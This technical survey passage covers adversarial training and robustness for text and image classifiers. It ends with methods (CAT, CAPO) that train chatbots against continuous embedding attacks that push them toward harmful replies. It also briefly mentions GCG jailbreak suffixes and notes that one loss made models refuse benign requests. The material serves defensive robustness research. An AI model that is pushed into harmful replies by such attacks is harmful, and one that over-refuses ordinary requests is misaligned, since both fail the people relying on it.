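On text, DDi at first looked far better than it was. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained the language model DeBERTa to classify short film reviews, searching for worst cases among the embeddings. Cevher is a co-author of this paper as well. They tested the classifiers with three word-level attacks and with DeepWordBug, which edits characters:

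| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | DDi, first test | DDi, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 33.7% | 39.2% | 31.8% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 19.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 26.7% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 26.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

In the first test, DDi seemed to triple the classifier's accuracy under TextFooler. TextFooler and PWWS choose edits based on how the model's probabilities change, and the DDi model's probabilities hardly changed. Even on texts altered by PWWS, it gave its chosen class an average probability of 99.91%, compared with 86.04% for the ordinary model.

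Raina and colleagues calibrated the model by dividing its raw scores by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme but leaves the predicted class unchanged. They ran the attacks on this calibrated copy and then tested the resulting texts on the original model. Almost all of the gain disappeared, and DDi did worse than PGD training under all four attacks.

They traced the overconfidence to scaling the gradient to length 1. Without that scaling, the DDi model's average confidence on altered texts was 86.16%. Adding the scaling to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%, but calibration lowered it to 18.8%. The experiment gives no reason to expect a practical gain for text classifiers, though it does not contradict the mathematics of the shortest vector.

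### When the search misses the worst text

An inexact search is a more serious problem than a tie. In the example with A and B, suppose the search can never find B, perhaps because it only replaces one word at a time. Training then reduces A's loss at every step. After five steps of 0.1, A's loss, the only one the developer sees, has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the worst-case loss, which is now B's, has risen from 1 to 1.5.

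For any search result x̂ and any set V(x) that contains U(x),

L(θ, x̂, y) ≤ φ(θ) ≤ max over z in V(x) of L(θ, z, y)

Averaged over the data, the loss that adversarial training reduces is a lower bound on the robust risk, and the loss that certified training reduces is an upper bound. A small upper bound therefore guarantees a small robust risk. A small lower bound does not, unless there is a limit on how far the search can fall short of the maximum loss. If the search always came within 0.1 of the maximum, the robust risk could be at most 0.1 above the adversarial training loss.

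*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" when the inner problem is solved inexactly, but reports that training still seems to work well in practice. Mądry and colleagues partly defend this use of the theorem by noting that a local maximum is an exact maximum over some smaller set, so the theorem applies to an adversary confined to that set. For text, the smaller set can be the list of candidates that the search tried. A step then lowers the worst loss over that list, apart from ties, but the next search may try a different list. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* also gives an example in which the gradient is zero at a point that does not maximise the loss, so training stops even though the worst loss could still go down.

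The choice of loss can also mislead a search. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose there are three labels and only two altered texts to search. The first text gets probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of the others, so the classifier is right, with a loss of 0.92. The second gets 0.45 for the correct label and 0.50 for one of the wrong ones, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. A search that maximises the loss exactly therefore returns the first text, which causes no error. Cevher recommends instead maximising the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. An exact search using this measure finds a misclassified input whenever one exists. With only two labels the problem does not arise, because a higher loss always means a smaller lead for the correct label.

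A relaxation does not depend on a search, since its bound holds for whatever parameters training produces. One way to compute such a bound is with interval bounds, which track the range of values each unit of the network could take. However, V(x) contains inputs the adversary cannot use. If the true worst loss is 0.7 and the relaxed one is 1.3, training tries to reduce a loss that may not correspond to any real text, which can lower ordinary accuracy.

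### Cases with an exact solution

Some inner problems on text are easy despite the size of U(x). Suppose the classifier's score is a sum of one contribution per position, as in a linear model that counts words. The best choice at each position then doesn't depend on the others. For "the film was good", let a higher score mean a more positive review, with these contributions:

- "film" 0.1, "movie" 0.2, "picture" −0.1
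- "good" 1.0, "fine" 0.3, "great" 1.5
- "the" and "was" 0

The original score is 1.1. The adversary takes the lowest entry in each list, which gives "the picture was fine" with a score of 0.2. For twenty words with eight synonyms each, the adversary compares 180 contributions instead of searching through 1.2 × 10¹⁹ texts.

An adversary allowed k changes finds the change at each position that lowers the score most, then makes the k changes with the largest drops. In the example, "fine" lowers the score by 0.7 and "picture" by 0.2, so with one change the worst text is "the film was fine". With more than two labels, the adversary repeats the calculation for each wrong label, maximising that label's lead over the correct one.

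Insertions and deletions complicate this because they shift the later symbols, but dynamic programming handles them. This method builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let s(c) be the amount by which symbol c raises the attacker's score wherever it appears, and let s* be the largest such amount. Let V(i, j) be the highest total obtainable from the first i symbols of x with j edits, starting from V(0, 0) = 0. Then V(i, j) is the largest of these four values, leaving out any with a negative index:

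- V(i − 1, j) + s(xᵢ), which keeps symbol i
- V(i − 1, j − 1) + s*, which replaces it
- V(i − 1, j − 1), which deletes it
- V(i, j − 1) + s*, which inserts a new symbol after it

The exact worst case within edit distance k is the largest of V(n, 0), …, V(n, k), where n is the length of x. For 100 characters and two edits, the table has 101 × 3 = 303 entries, compared with the earlier upper bound of about 32 million strings. If the score depends on pairs of neighbouring symbols, the table must also record the last symbol written, which multiplies its size by the size of the alphabet.

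An exact search also makes mistakes in the definition of U(x) more harmful. If U(x) allows one word edit and "awful" has the most negative score, an exact search will always return "the film was awful" with the label "positive", while a weaker search might miss it.

### Hardness in general

No such shortcut is known for an arbitrary classifier. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that choosing the best substitutions under a budget is NP-hard, even for some classifiers whose score is a convex function of the embeddings. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target t. Suppose that keeping the word at position i contributes 0, replacing it contributes aᵢ, and the attacker's score is highest when the total is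 exactly t. An algorithm that always found the highest-scoring text could then be used to solve subset sum.

Verifying an ordinary network over an L-infinity ball is also NP-hard, so this hardness is not specific to text. It also describes the worst case, and a particular trained classifier may be easier. If the number of changes is fixed, trying every combination takes time polynomial in the length of the text. That can still be far too slow for training. For example, with up to three changes and eight synonyms per word, a 200-word review has about 674 million variants.

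### Greedy search with diminishing returns

Greedy search has a guarantee for some classifiers between the additive case and the general one. Let f(S) be the highest score for the attacker's chosen wrong label when only the positions in S may change. The function f is submodular if adding a position to a set never raises f by more than adding it to any subset of that set. A greedy search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the position that raises f the most. If f is submodular, the search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase possible within the budget.

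When greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 0.632 of the largest possible increase in the score, its result also gives an upper bound on that increase. If the search raises the score by 0.6, no permitted set of changes can raise it by more than 0.6/0.632, or about 0.95. Without submodularity, greedy search can fail badly. Two swaps may each have no effect alone but flip the label together, so a search that adds one position at a time can miss both.

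Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified text classifiers. The first is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. Once one window gives a high response, changes elsewhere help only if they exceed it, which is where the diminishing returns come from. The theorem requires that

- the windows do not overlap,
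- the weights after the filters are not negative,
- every permitted substitution leaves each filter's response at least as high as before, and
- the network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities.

The second classifier is a recurrent network, which processes the text one word at a time and updates a hidden state. The theorem applies only if the hidden state is a single number and the weights on that state and on the output are positive. The activation function must also be non-decreasing and concave (its slope never increases), which rules out ReLU.

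For the recurrent network, dynamic programming can also find the exact maximum, without requiring concavity. A higher hidden state at one step can never lower the final score, so the adversary needs to keep only the highest state reachable with each number of changes. The greedy guarantee is therefore more useful for the convolutional network.

The classifiers in the experiments were more complex than those in the theorems. The recurrent one was an LSTM with 512 hidden units, and the convolutional one used dropout. On the latter, Lei and colleagues compared three ways to replace up to 20% of the words. The gradient method replaces the score with a linear approximation, which makes the problem additive, and solves that exactly. Greedy search swaps one word at a time and measures the real score. Their own method uses the gradient to pick up to five words per round, then tries combinations of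 substitutes for them on the real classifier. The attack success rates were:

| Dataset | Gradient method | Greedy search | Gradient-guided greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (real or fake) | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| E-mail (spam or not) | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The exact solution of the approximate problem was the weakest attack on all three datasets. Lei and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that synonyms can have distant embeddings. The strongest attack was the one the 63% guarantee does not cover. Part of its lead over greedy search may come from dropout, which was active during the attack and added noise that could hide the effect of a single swap.

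## Semantic sets built from transformations and learned generators

Recolouring or tilting a photograph changes its pixels far more than a usable norm ball allows, although its label stays the same. Researchers bring such changes within reach of gradient search by describing each one with a few numbers and searching over those:

x′ = g(x, z), with U(x) = { g(x, z) : z in Z }

Here z is a control such as an angle or a shift in hue, g is the program or neural network that applies it, and Z is a simple region such as an interval or a ball. A norm ball is the special case g(x, z) = x + z. A brightness shift of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves pixels by 51/255, over six times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, but one number describes it.

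The set U(x) is usually curved. Averaging a photograph tilted left with the same one tilted right gives a double exposure, which is not in the set. The search avoids this problem by moving and projecting in Z, where projecting only requires clipping a number or shortening a vector.

The chain rule turns pixel gradients into a gradient for z. Suppose an image has three pixels, and the loss gradients for them are 3, −1 and 1. A brightness shift changes all three pixels equally, so its gradient is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, and the search brightens the whole image. This includes the second pixel, although brightening that pixel alone would lower the loss.

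If g is continuous in z and Z is closed and bounded, U(x) is compact and Danskin's theorem applies as before. The loss can still have many local maxima in z. Training also leaves out realistic changes that g cannot produce, and it uses the wrong label when g produces an image for which y is no longer correct.

An early example, *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), used a renderer, a program that draws an image from a description of a scene. The renderer also computed how each pixel's colour depends on the lighting and the object's shape, so gradients could guide the search for lighting and shapes that fool a classifier. The paper added the resulting images to the training data.

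### Chains of simple edits

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines six changes to an image. Hue may rotate through the full colour circle, saturation and contrast may be multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, brightness may shift by up to 0.2, and the image may rotate by up to 10 degrees. The sixth change is L-infinity noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

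The order of the changes matters. A pixel of 0.5 that is brightened by 0.2 and then multiplied by 1.3 ends at 0.91, but in the reverse order it ends at 0.85. The search therefore chooses both the strengths and the order:

1. Pick an order and a random starting strength for each change.
2. Apply the first change and adjust its strength by several gradient steps, clipping it to its interval.
3. Pass the altered image to the next change, and continue to the end of the chain.
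4. Update the order and repeat.

Six changes can be applied in 720 orders. Hsiung and colleagues search these orders with gradients, using a square table of weights whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Each row blends the six changes into one step, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the weights. After each update, the method restores the sums to 1 and converts the table back into an order. Their training method, generalized adversarial training (GAT), uses either this search or random orders. They start it from a network already trained against L-infinity noise, because training from scratch was unstable.

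The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one architecture, ResNet-50, under attacks that search for the order:

| Training | Unaltered images | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity PGD | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| GAT, random order | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| GAT, searched order | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training against L-infinity noise roughly halved accuracy under the semantic changes. The same happened on ImageNet, where accuracy under the five changes was 20.6% after ordinary training, 9.0% after L-infinity training and 38.9% after GAT. GAT's advantage on ImageNet comes from combinations of changes. Under hue changes alone, it scored 51.0% and the ordinary model scored 50.9%, although the ordinary model was much more accurate on unaltered images (76.1% against 60.0%).

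*The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar weakness. It rotates the hue of test images in steps of 36 degrees, and the L-infinity-trained model loses the most accuracy of nine models. The suggested explanation is that adversarial training discourages a network from using fine texture, which may make it rely more on colour. The comparison doesn't test this directly.

The inner problem is not easy even when there are only a few controls to adjust. Hsiung and colleagues also tried adjusting all the strengths at once, for a given order of changes. Against the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model, this attack succeeded on 72.0% of the images the model had originally classified correctly, whereas adjusting the strengths one at a time succeeded on about 96%. A grid search over the five semantic strengths was also weaker, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of changes.

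Training on random semantic changes produces less robustness than searching for adversarial ones. On a second architecture, WideResNet-34, Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes to the training images and then ran ordinary L-infinity adversarial training on them. Even when this training started from an L-infinity-robust model, accuracy under the five changes reached only 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for GAT with random orders.

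Allowing every hue assumes that colour never determines the label. That is mostly reasonable for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but not for a robot told to pick up an object of a particular colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its defence, ChromaGuard, keeps hue fixed during training because the task can depend on it, and widely varies brightness, sharpness, contrast and saturation, which don't affect the task. On a task that depends on colour, the robot succeeded in 88.8% of trials under an attack with a spotlight. When training used narrower ranges for brightness and saturation, it succeeded in only 45.0%.

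### Sets learned from pairs

Nobody has a simple formula for fog or evening light, but pairs of pictures with and without the change may be available. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn g from such pairs with a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. For a pair (x, x̃), where x̃ is the altered version of x:

1. The encoder reads both images and outputs a normal distribution over codes z that describe the change.
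2. The prior network reads only x and outputs its own normal distribution over codes, with mean μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x).
3. The decoder g takes x and a code from the encoder and tries to reproduce x̃.

Training rewards accurate reproduction and penalises the gap between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The encoder is then no longer necessary, and the learned set is

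U(x) = { g(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

The radius ε is just large enough to contain the encoder's mean code for every pair in a validation set. Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small.

They require two properties of such a set. The *necessary subset* property holds for a pair (x, x̃) if some member of U(x) is within a chosen distance δ of x̃. The *sufficient likelihood* property holds if the average likelihood of x̃, over u drawn at random from the ball, is at least a chosen threshold. The first property makes the set suitable for worst-case training, and the second for generating random training examples.

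Their theorems derive both properties from how well the networks have been trained. Let D be the bound that the training objective gives on the average squared reconstruction error, using codes from the encoder. Let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Theorem 1 says that some code within the radius

ε = B·r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

gives a squared error of at most D/(1 − α). Each Kᵢ limits the KL gap in one of the k dimensions of the code, and B is a constant that depends on them.

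The main step of the proof is an averaging argument. If the average error is 0.01 and a ball holds half the probability, the ball must contain a point with an error of at most 0.02, since otherwise the average would be higher. The KL terms then limit how far the encoder's ball can extend beyond the prior's. Theorem 2 bounds the average error over random codes from the prior by D·H/(1 − α), where the factor H grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. A low error also means a high likelihood, because the decoder's distribution is normal with fixed variance.

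Neither theorem limits how far a member of U(x) can be from x̃. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a triangular spike of height a and base 2/a². Its area is 1/a, so as a grows, the average error goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity. They argue that a large deviation can be legitimate, since a rotated digit is far from the upright one in pixels. But adversarial training selects high-loss points, and the theorems don't guarantee that those points keep their label.

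### Results with learned sets

The main experiment applied twelve corruptions, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to CIFAR-10 images at the highest severity, producing 600,000 altered training images. The learned set closely approximated the real test corruptions, with a mean error of 0.005. Wong and Kolter trained the classifier against seven-step PGD in u over the whole ball, which had radius 28. They then tested it with 50-step attacks at smaller radii, including 3.9 and 10.2, which contain 50% and 75% of the encoded corruptions.

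| Training | Unaltered | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the real corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random members of the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
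| Adversarial on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

(The paper's text contrasts 66% with 17.8% for training on the real corrupted images, but at the same radius the second figure is 37.2%.)

At the smaller radius, most of the gain came from using the generator, since random members did nearly as well as adversarial ones. At the larger radius, the worst-case search added 12 points. L-infinity training helped here but hurt under Hsiung and colleagues' colour changes and rotations, so its effect depends on the semantic set.

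A second experiment used about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at every pixel. Adversarial training on the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy under attack at the full radius, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. On unattacked photographs, adversarial training gave lower accuracy, 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

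Other methods learn g without pairs. In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) use StyleGAN, which generates photographs from codes. They find the code of a real photograph, identify directions in code space that change features such as head angle or lighting, and search a small ball along those directions for high loss. The directions must suit the task, because a change of expression preserves the label when the task is recognising a person but can change it when the task is detecting a smile.

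They report ordinary accuracy, which rose from 92.4% to 94.2% on cats and from 84.2% to 86.3% on detecting smiles, but not accuracy under a worst-case search. Random changes to the codes gave 86.1% on smiles and did better than the full method on age. They claim a gain of about 8% over pixel-based adversarial training, but the largest difference in the reported results is 2.3 points.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) continues this line of work. Its topics include robustness to changes in brightness, contrast and hue in photographs of house numbers, and robustness to erased regions using a learned model of the change.

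### What a guarantee in z covers

A guarantee over a ball of codes covers only the images that g produces from that ball. If g reproduces a foggy photograph with a small error, the guarantee applies to the reproduction, and the classifier may still misclassify the real photograph. The radius also determines which kinds of change are covered. In Wong and Kolter's corruption set, a radius of 5 includes all the JPEG compression and defocus blur but leaves out fog, frost and snow.

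They also computed certificates by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. They added the noise to the code. At the largest noise level they tried, 39.4% of test images had a certificate at radius 3.9 and none had one at radius 10.2. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The certificate guarantees that the vote over g(x, δ + noise) stays the same when the adversary shifts the code by δ and the noise is added to the shifted code. A deployed system receives only the altered image x′ = g(x, δ), so it votes over g(x′, noise). For pixel noise the two votes are the same, because adding δ and then the noise is the same as adding their sum. Rotation angles also add up, apart from small errors from redrawing the pixels. A learned generator need not have this property, and if it doesn't, the certificate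 does not directly cover the deployed system's vote.

### Sets bounded by a learned distance

Instead of generating changes, a network can measure how different two images look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of an image classifier. If φ(x) is the vector of suitably scaled activations, then

U(x) = { x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε }

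The ball is now in the output space of φ, and the search must find images that φ maps into it. There is no formula for projecting an image back into this set, so Laidlaw and colleagues developed two approximate searches.

Perceptual PGD approximates φ by a linear function near the current image, which gives a formula for the best small step. The formula involves inverting a huge matrix, so the method approximates the step and then approximately projects the result. The Lagrangian attack maximises

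L(x′) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

The second term is zero inside the set and grows outside it. L is the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. The attack adjusts the weight λ until it finds a damaging image inside the set. Training uses a faster version that doesn't search for λ and may produce images outside the set.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement. Participants saw two images for one second each and said whether they were the same. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference, across seven kinds of attack at several strengths.

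On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five attacks that perceptual training had not used: L-infinity and Euclidean noise, JPEG-based changes, spatial warping and recolouring. Perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy on this test, compared with 12.3% for Euclidean training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 81.7% for L-infinity training.

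The same model had only 2.4% accuracy under the Lagrangian attack, which measured LPIPS with AlexNet, whereas the model had trained on a set bounded by its own activations. A model trained with AlexNet-based LPIPS had 1.6% accuracy. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang et al., 2022) applied a general solver for constrained problems to a perceptually trained model at a radius of 0.5. The solver's attack succeeded on every image, compared with 97.0% for the Lagrangian attack and 38.5% for perceptual PGD. The fast search used in training exceeded the distance limit in 41.6% or 73.8% of cases, depending on the loss.

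Perceptual training did not help against Hsiung and colleagues' semantic changes either. Under all five changes on CIFAR-10, one perceptually trained model scored 17.5%, well below the ordinary model's 44.2%. A likely reason is that a large hue rotation is plainly visible and so lies outside the perceptual set.

### What text shares and what it lacks

Text can have controls such as tense, formality or length. Five controls with three settings each give only 243 versions of a sentence, so a computer can try them all without using gradients. A sentence and its paraphrase can also serve as the pair x and x̃.

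Part of Wong and Kolter's theory also applies to paraphrases. Their averaging argument works for any non-negative error, so the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the paraphrase can replace the squared pixel error. But the guarantee becomes weak. If this quantity averages 5 and the ball holds half the probability, some code in the ball has a value of at most 10, which guarantees the paraphrase a probability of only about 1 in 22,000, so the decoder might never write it.

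Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending perceptual training to text, which would require a distance that tracks meaning as closely as LPIPS tracks appearance. The sentence encoders that Chiang and Lee tested barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms, so they do not provide such a distance.

The main obstacle for text is the lack of a smooth generator from the latent vector z to sentences. As z changes, a text decoder outputs the same sentence for a while and then switches abruptly to another, so the gradient of the loss with respect to z is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches.

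*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a possible substitute. It surveys attacks that use diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. For images, an attack converts a photograph into a noisy code and uses gradients to adjust the code so that the restored picture fools a classifier. The proposed text version does this with a prompt's embeddings, guided by a judge's score. Its gradients depend on embeddings that lie between those of real words, as in methods that perturb embeddings directly, while methods that train a prompt generator can learn from scores alone. According to the survey, there is far less work on text than on images.

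Randomised smoothing needs no gradient through g, so adding noise to a sentence generator's latent code could still give a robustness certificate. The certificate would cover only sentences the generator can produce, and the smoothed classifier's majority vote would have to be correct when its input is an altered sentence, without the original or its latent code.

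## Replacing text edits with changes to embeddings

Developers can run the inner maximisation on a text's embeddings instead of on its words. If X is the list of embeddings, the objective becomes

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, y) ]

where δ is a continuous perturbation. PGD works here as it does for pixels, so a few gradient steps replace a long series of trial edits. However, the points it visits rarely match real words, so an attacker who sends text has a different set to choose from, and robustness on one set need not carry over to the other.

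### Balls around word vectors

*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2016 paper by Miyato and colleagues among the work that embedding methods build on. FreeLB, which came after the 2016 paper, takes several gradient steps on the perturbation δ within a ball. It also computes the gradient for the model's parameters at each step, accumulates these gradients, and uses them to update the parameters once. PGD training for images updates the parameters using only the gradient at the last point.

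FreeLB first drew attention for improving ordinary accuracy. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the stronger RoBERTa-large. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry that still used the method on a small model, where a consistency penalty gave the same score with less compute. The team left FreeLB out of its larger model because it required too much compute.

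A small example shows why a ball may not protect against synonyms. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and a classifier gives the vector (a, b) a score of 1 − 0.5a + 2b, where a positive score means a positive review:

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "good" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| fine | (3, 0) | 3 | −0.5 |
| great | (0, 4) | 4 | 9 |
| bad | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

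A ball of radius 0.4 around "good" contains no other word. The lowest score in it is 1 − 0.4 × √(0.5² + 2²), or about 0.18, so the classifier is correct everywhere in the ball, but it still mislabels "fine". The ball needs a radius of 3 to include "fine", but it would then also contain "bad", which training would label as positive.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared embedding balls with other defences on a small BERT model that classified film reviews. They averaged attack success rates (ASR) over four word-substitution attacks, on the long IMDB reviews and on a set of short reviews:

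| Training | Accuracy, IMDB | ASR, IMDB | ASR, short reviews | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 63.8% | 62.0% | 79 min |
| PGD in an embedding ball | 93.8% | 66.2% | 60.5% | 158 min |
| Word swaps (A2T) | 92.6% | 59.5% | 56.1% | 1,601 min |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model (A2T_MLM) | 92.7% | 49.2% | 57.2% | 1,494 min |
| Back-translation | 93.4% | 41.6% | 56.5% | 211 min |

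The embedding ball gave the best ordinary accuracy and almost no average robustness, but its effect varied widely between attacks. On IMDB, embedding training lowered the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0% but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. Back-translation, which adds reviews translated into another language and back, did best on IMDB without any adversary. These results are a weak test of balls in general because the radius was only 0.003 and the search took three steps.

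A larger radius helps only up to a point. In tests by Formento and colleagues, FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB with a larger ball, raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 13.8% to 16.4%. When they ran its search for about 30 steps and mapped each vector back to a word, "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". Training with that many steps weakened the defence.

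### The hull of the synonyms

A convex hull, here the set of all weighted averages of the permitted words' embeddings, fits the synonym list more closely than a ball does. In the example, the hull of "good", "fine" and "great" is a triangle with an area of 6, while a disc around "good" that reaches "great" has an area of about 50. The triangle also leaves out "bad", though it would include "bad" if that word's embedding lay between those of the synonyms.

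*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) trains on mixtures of a word's embedding with those of its synonyms. The mixing weights are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they sum to 1. For example, the embeddings of "good", "fine" and "great" might get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To test whether the mixing itself helps, the paper includes a baseline that replaces every word with a random synonym.

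Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC) searches the hull for a harmful mixture. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) argues that a search space should include every permitted substitution, contain as little else as possible, and be convex so that gradient methods work well. The paper calls the hull the theoretical optimum because it is the smallest convex set that contains all the substitutes. The hull is optimal only among convex sets, since the list of words itself is smaller.

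Maximizing the loss over the hull gives the exact worst case when the loss is a convex function of the embeddings. A convex function's value at a weighted average of points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points, which can't exceed the largest of them, so some real word attains the maximum over the hull. The same holds for whole texts if the loss is convex in all the embeddings together, because mixing the embeddings independently at each position gives a weighted average of real texts.

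Cross-entropy has this property when the scores are linear in the embeddings. In the example with two labels, the loss is log(1 + exp(−score)). Its highest value in the triangle is 0.97, at "fine", compared with 0.31 at "good".

A deep network's loss is generally not convex in the embeddings. Suppose the loss is 0.3 at both "good" and "fine" but 1.2 halfway between them. If these are the only permitted words, the true worst loss is 0.3, and the maximum over the hull is only an upper bound. A gradient search may not find that maximum, so the loss it finds is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst text's loss, and it may not be the loss of any text.

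### Aligning clean and attacked texts

SemRoDe starts from the observation that word swaps often move embeddings further than a ball allows. Formento and colleagues therefore use real attacks to generate the training texts and then work on the model's internal features:

1. Before training, attack 10% of the training texts with a word-level method such as TextFooler.
2. During training, compute the model's final features for clean texts and for attacked texts.
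3. Minimise the ordinary loss on clean texts plus λ times a distance between the two sets of features.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar features are within each set with how similar they are across the sets, and it is zero when the two distributions match. On short film reviews, BERT achieved these accuracies:

| Training | No attack | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
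|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| A2T | 86.8% | 18.0% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| SemRoDe, trained on TextFooler texts | 85.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| SemRoDe, trained on PWWS texts | 86.0% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |

Training on texts from one attack protected almost equally well against the other attacks, even though the attacks draw their substitutes from different sources. SemRoDe also took about a quarter of FreeLB++'s computing time, including the time to generate the attacked texts. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data as ordinary examples gave only 11.8% accuracy under TextFooler, so SemRoDe's gain came from the alignment.

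The method aligns the two sets overall but does not ensure that an attacked positive review ends up near other positive reviews. Formento and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they don't expect the method to be robust to perturbations that exist only in embedding space. The calibration test that erased DDi's gains would also be useful here.

### Continuous adversarial training for chatbots

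Chatbots must produce safe outputs, so the inner search looks for a perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply more likely. Searching real text for such a perturbation takes a lot of compute. For example, R2D2, an earlier adversarial training method, uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of tokens to the prompt and needs thousands of passes through the model.

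Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, move the prompt's embeddings instead. Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), repeats these steps:

1. Take ten gradient steps on δ to raise the probability of ŷ, keeping each token's perturbation within a ball of radius ε.
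2. Compute the "toward" loss, −log p(y | x + δ), which rewards the refusal under attack.
3. Compute the "away" loss, log p(ŷ | x + δ), which penalises the harmful reply under attack.
4. Add the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, called the utility loss, and update the model.

The away loss has no minimum, because log p(ŷ) falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training and produce models that refused benign requests, so they cut it off, usually at −5. They also used seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

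Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It adapts identity preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one reply to another without moving too far from the original model p₀. Let

h = log [ p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log [ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². (The printed objective has a minus sign in front, which would be correct for the related logarithmic loss but not for this one.) With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. At that target, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's is e² (about 7.4) times as high for the attacked model as for the original model without an attack. The loss rises if h goes above 2, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

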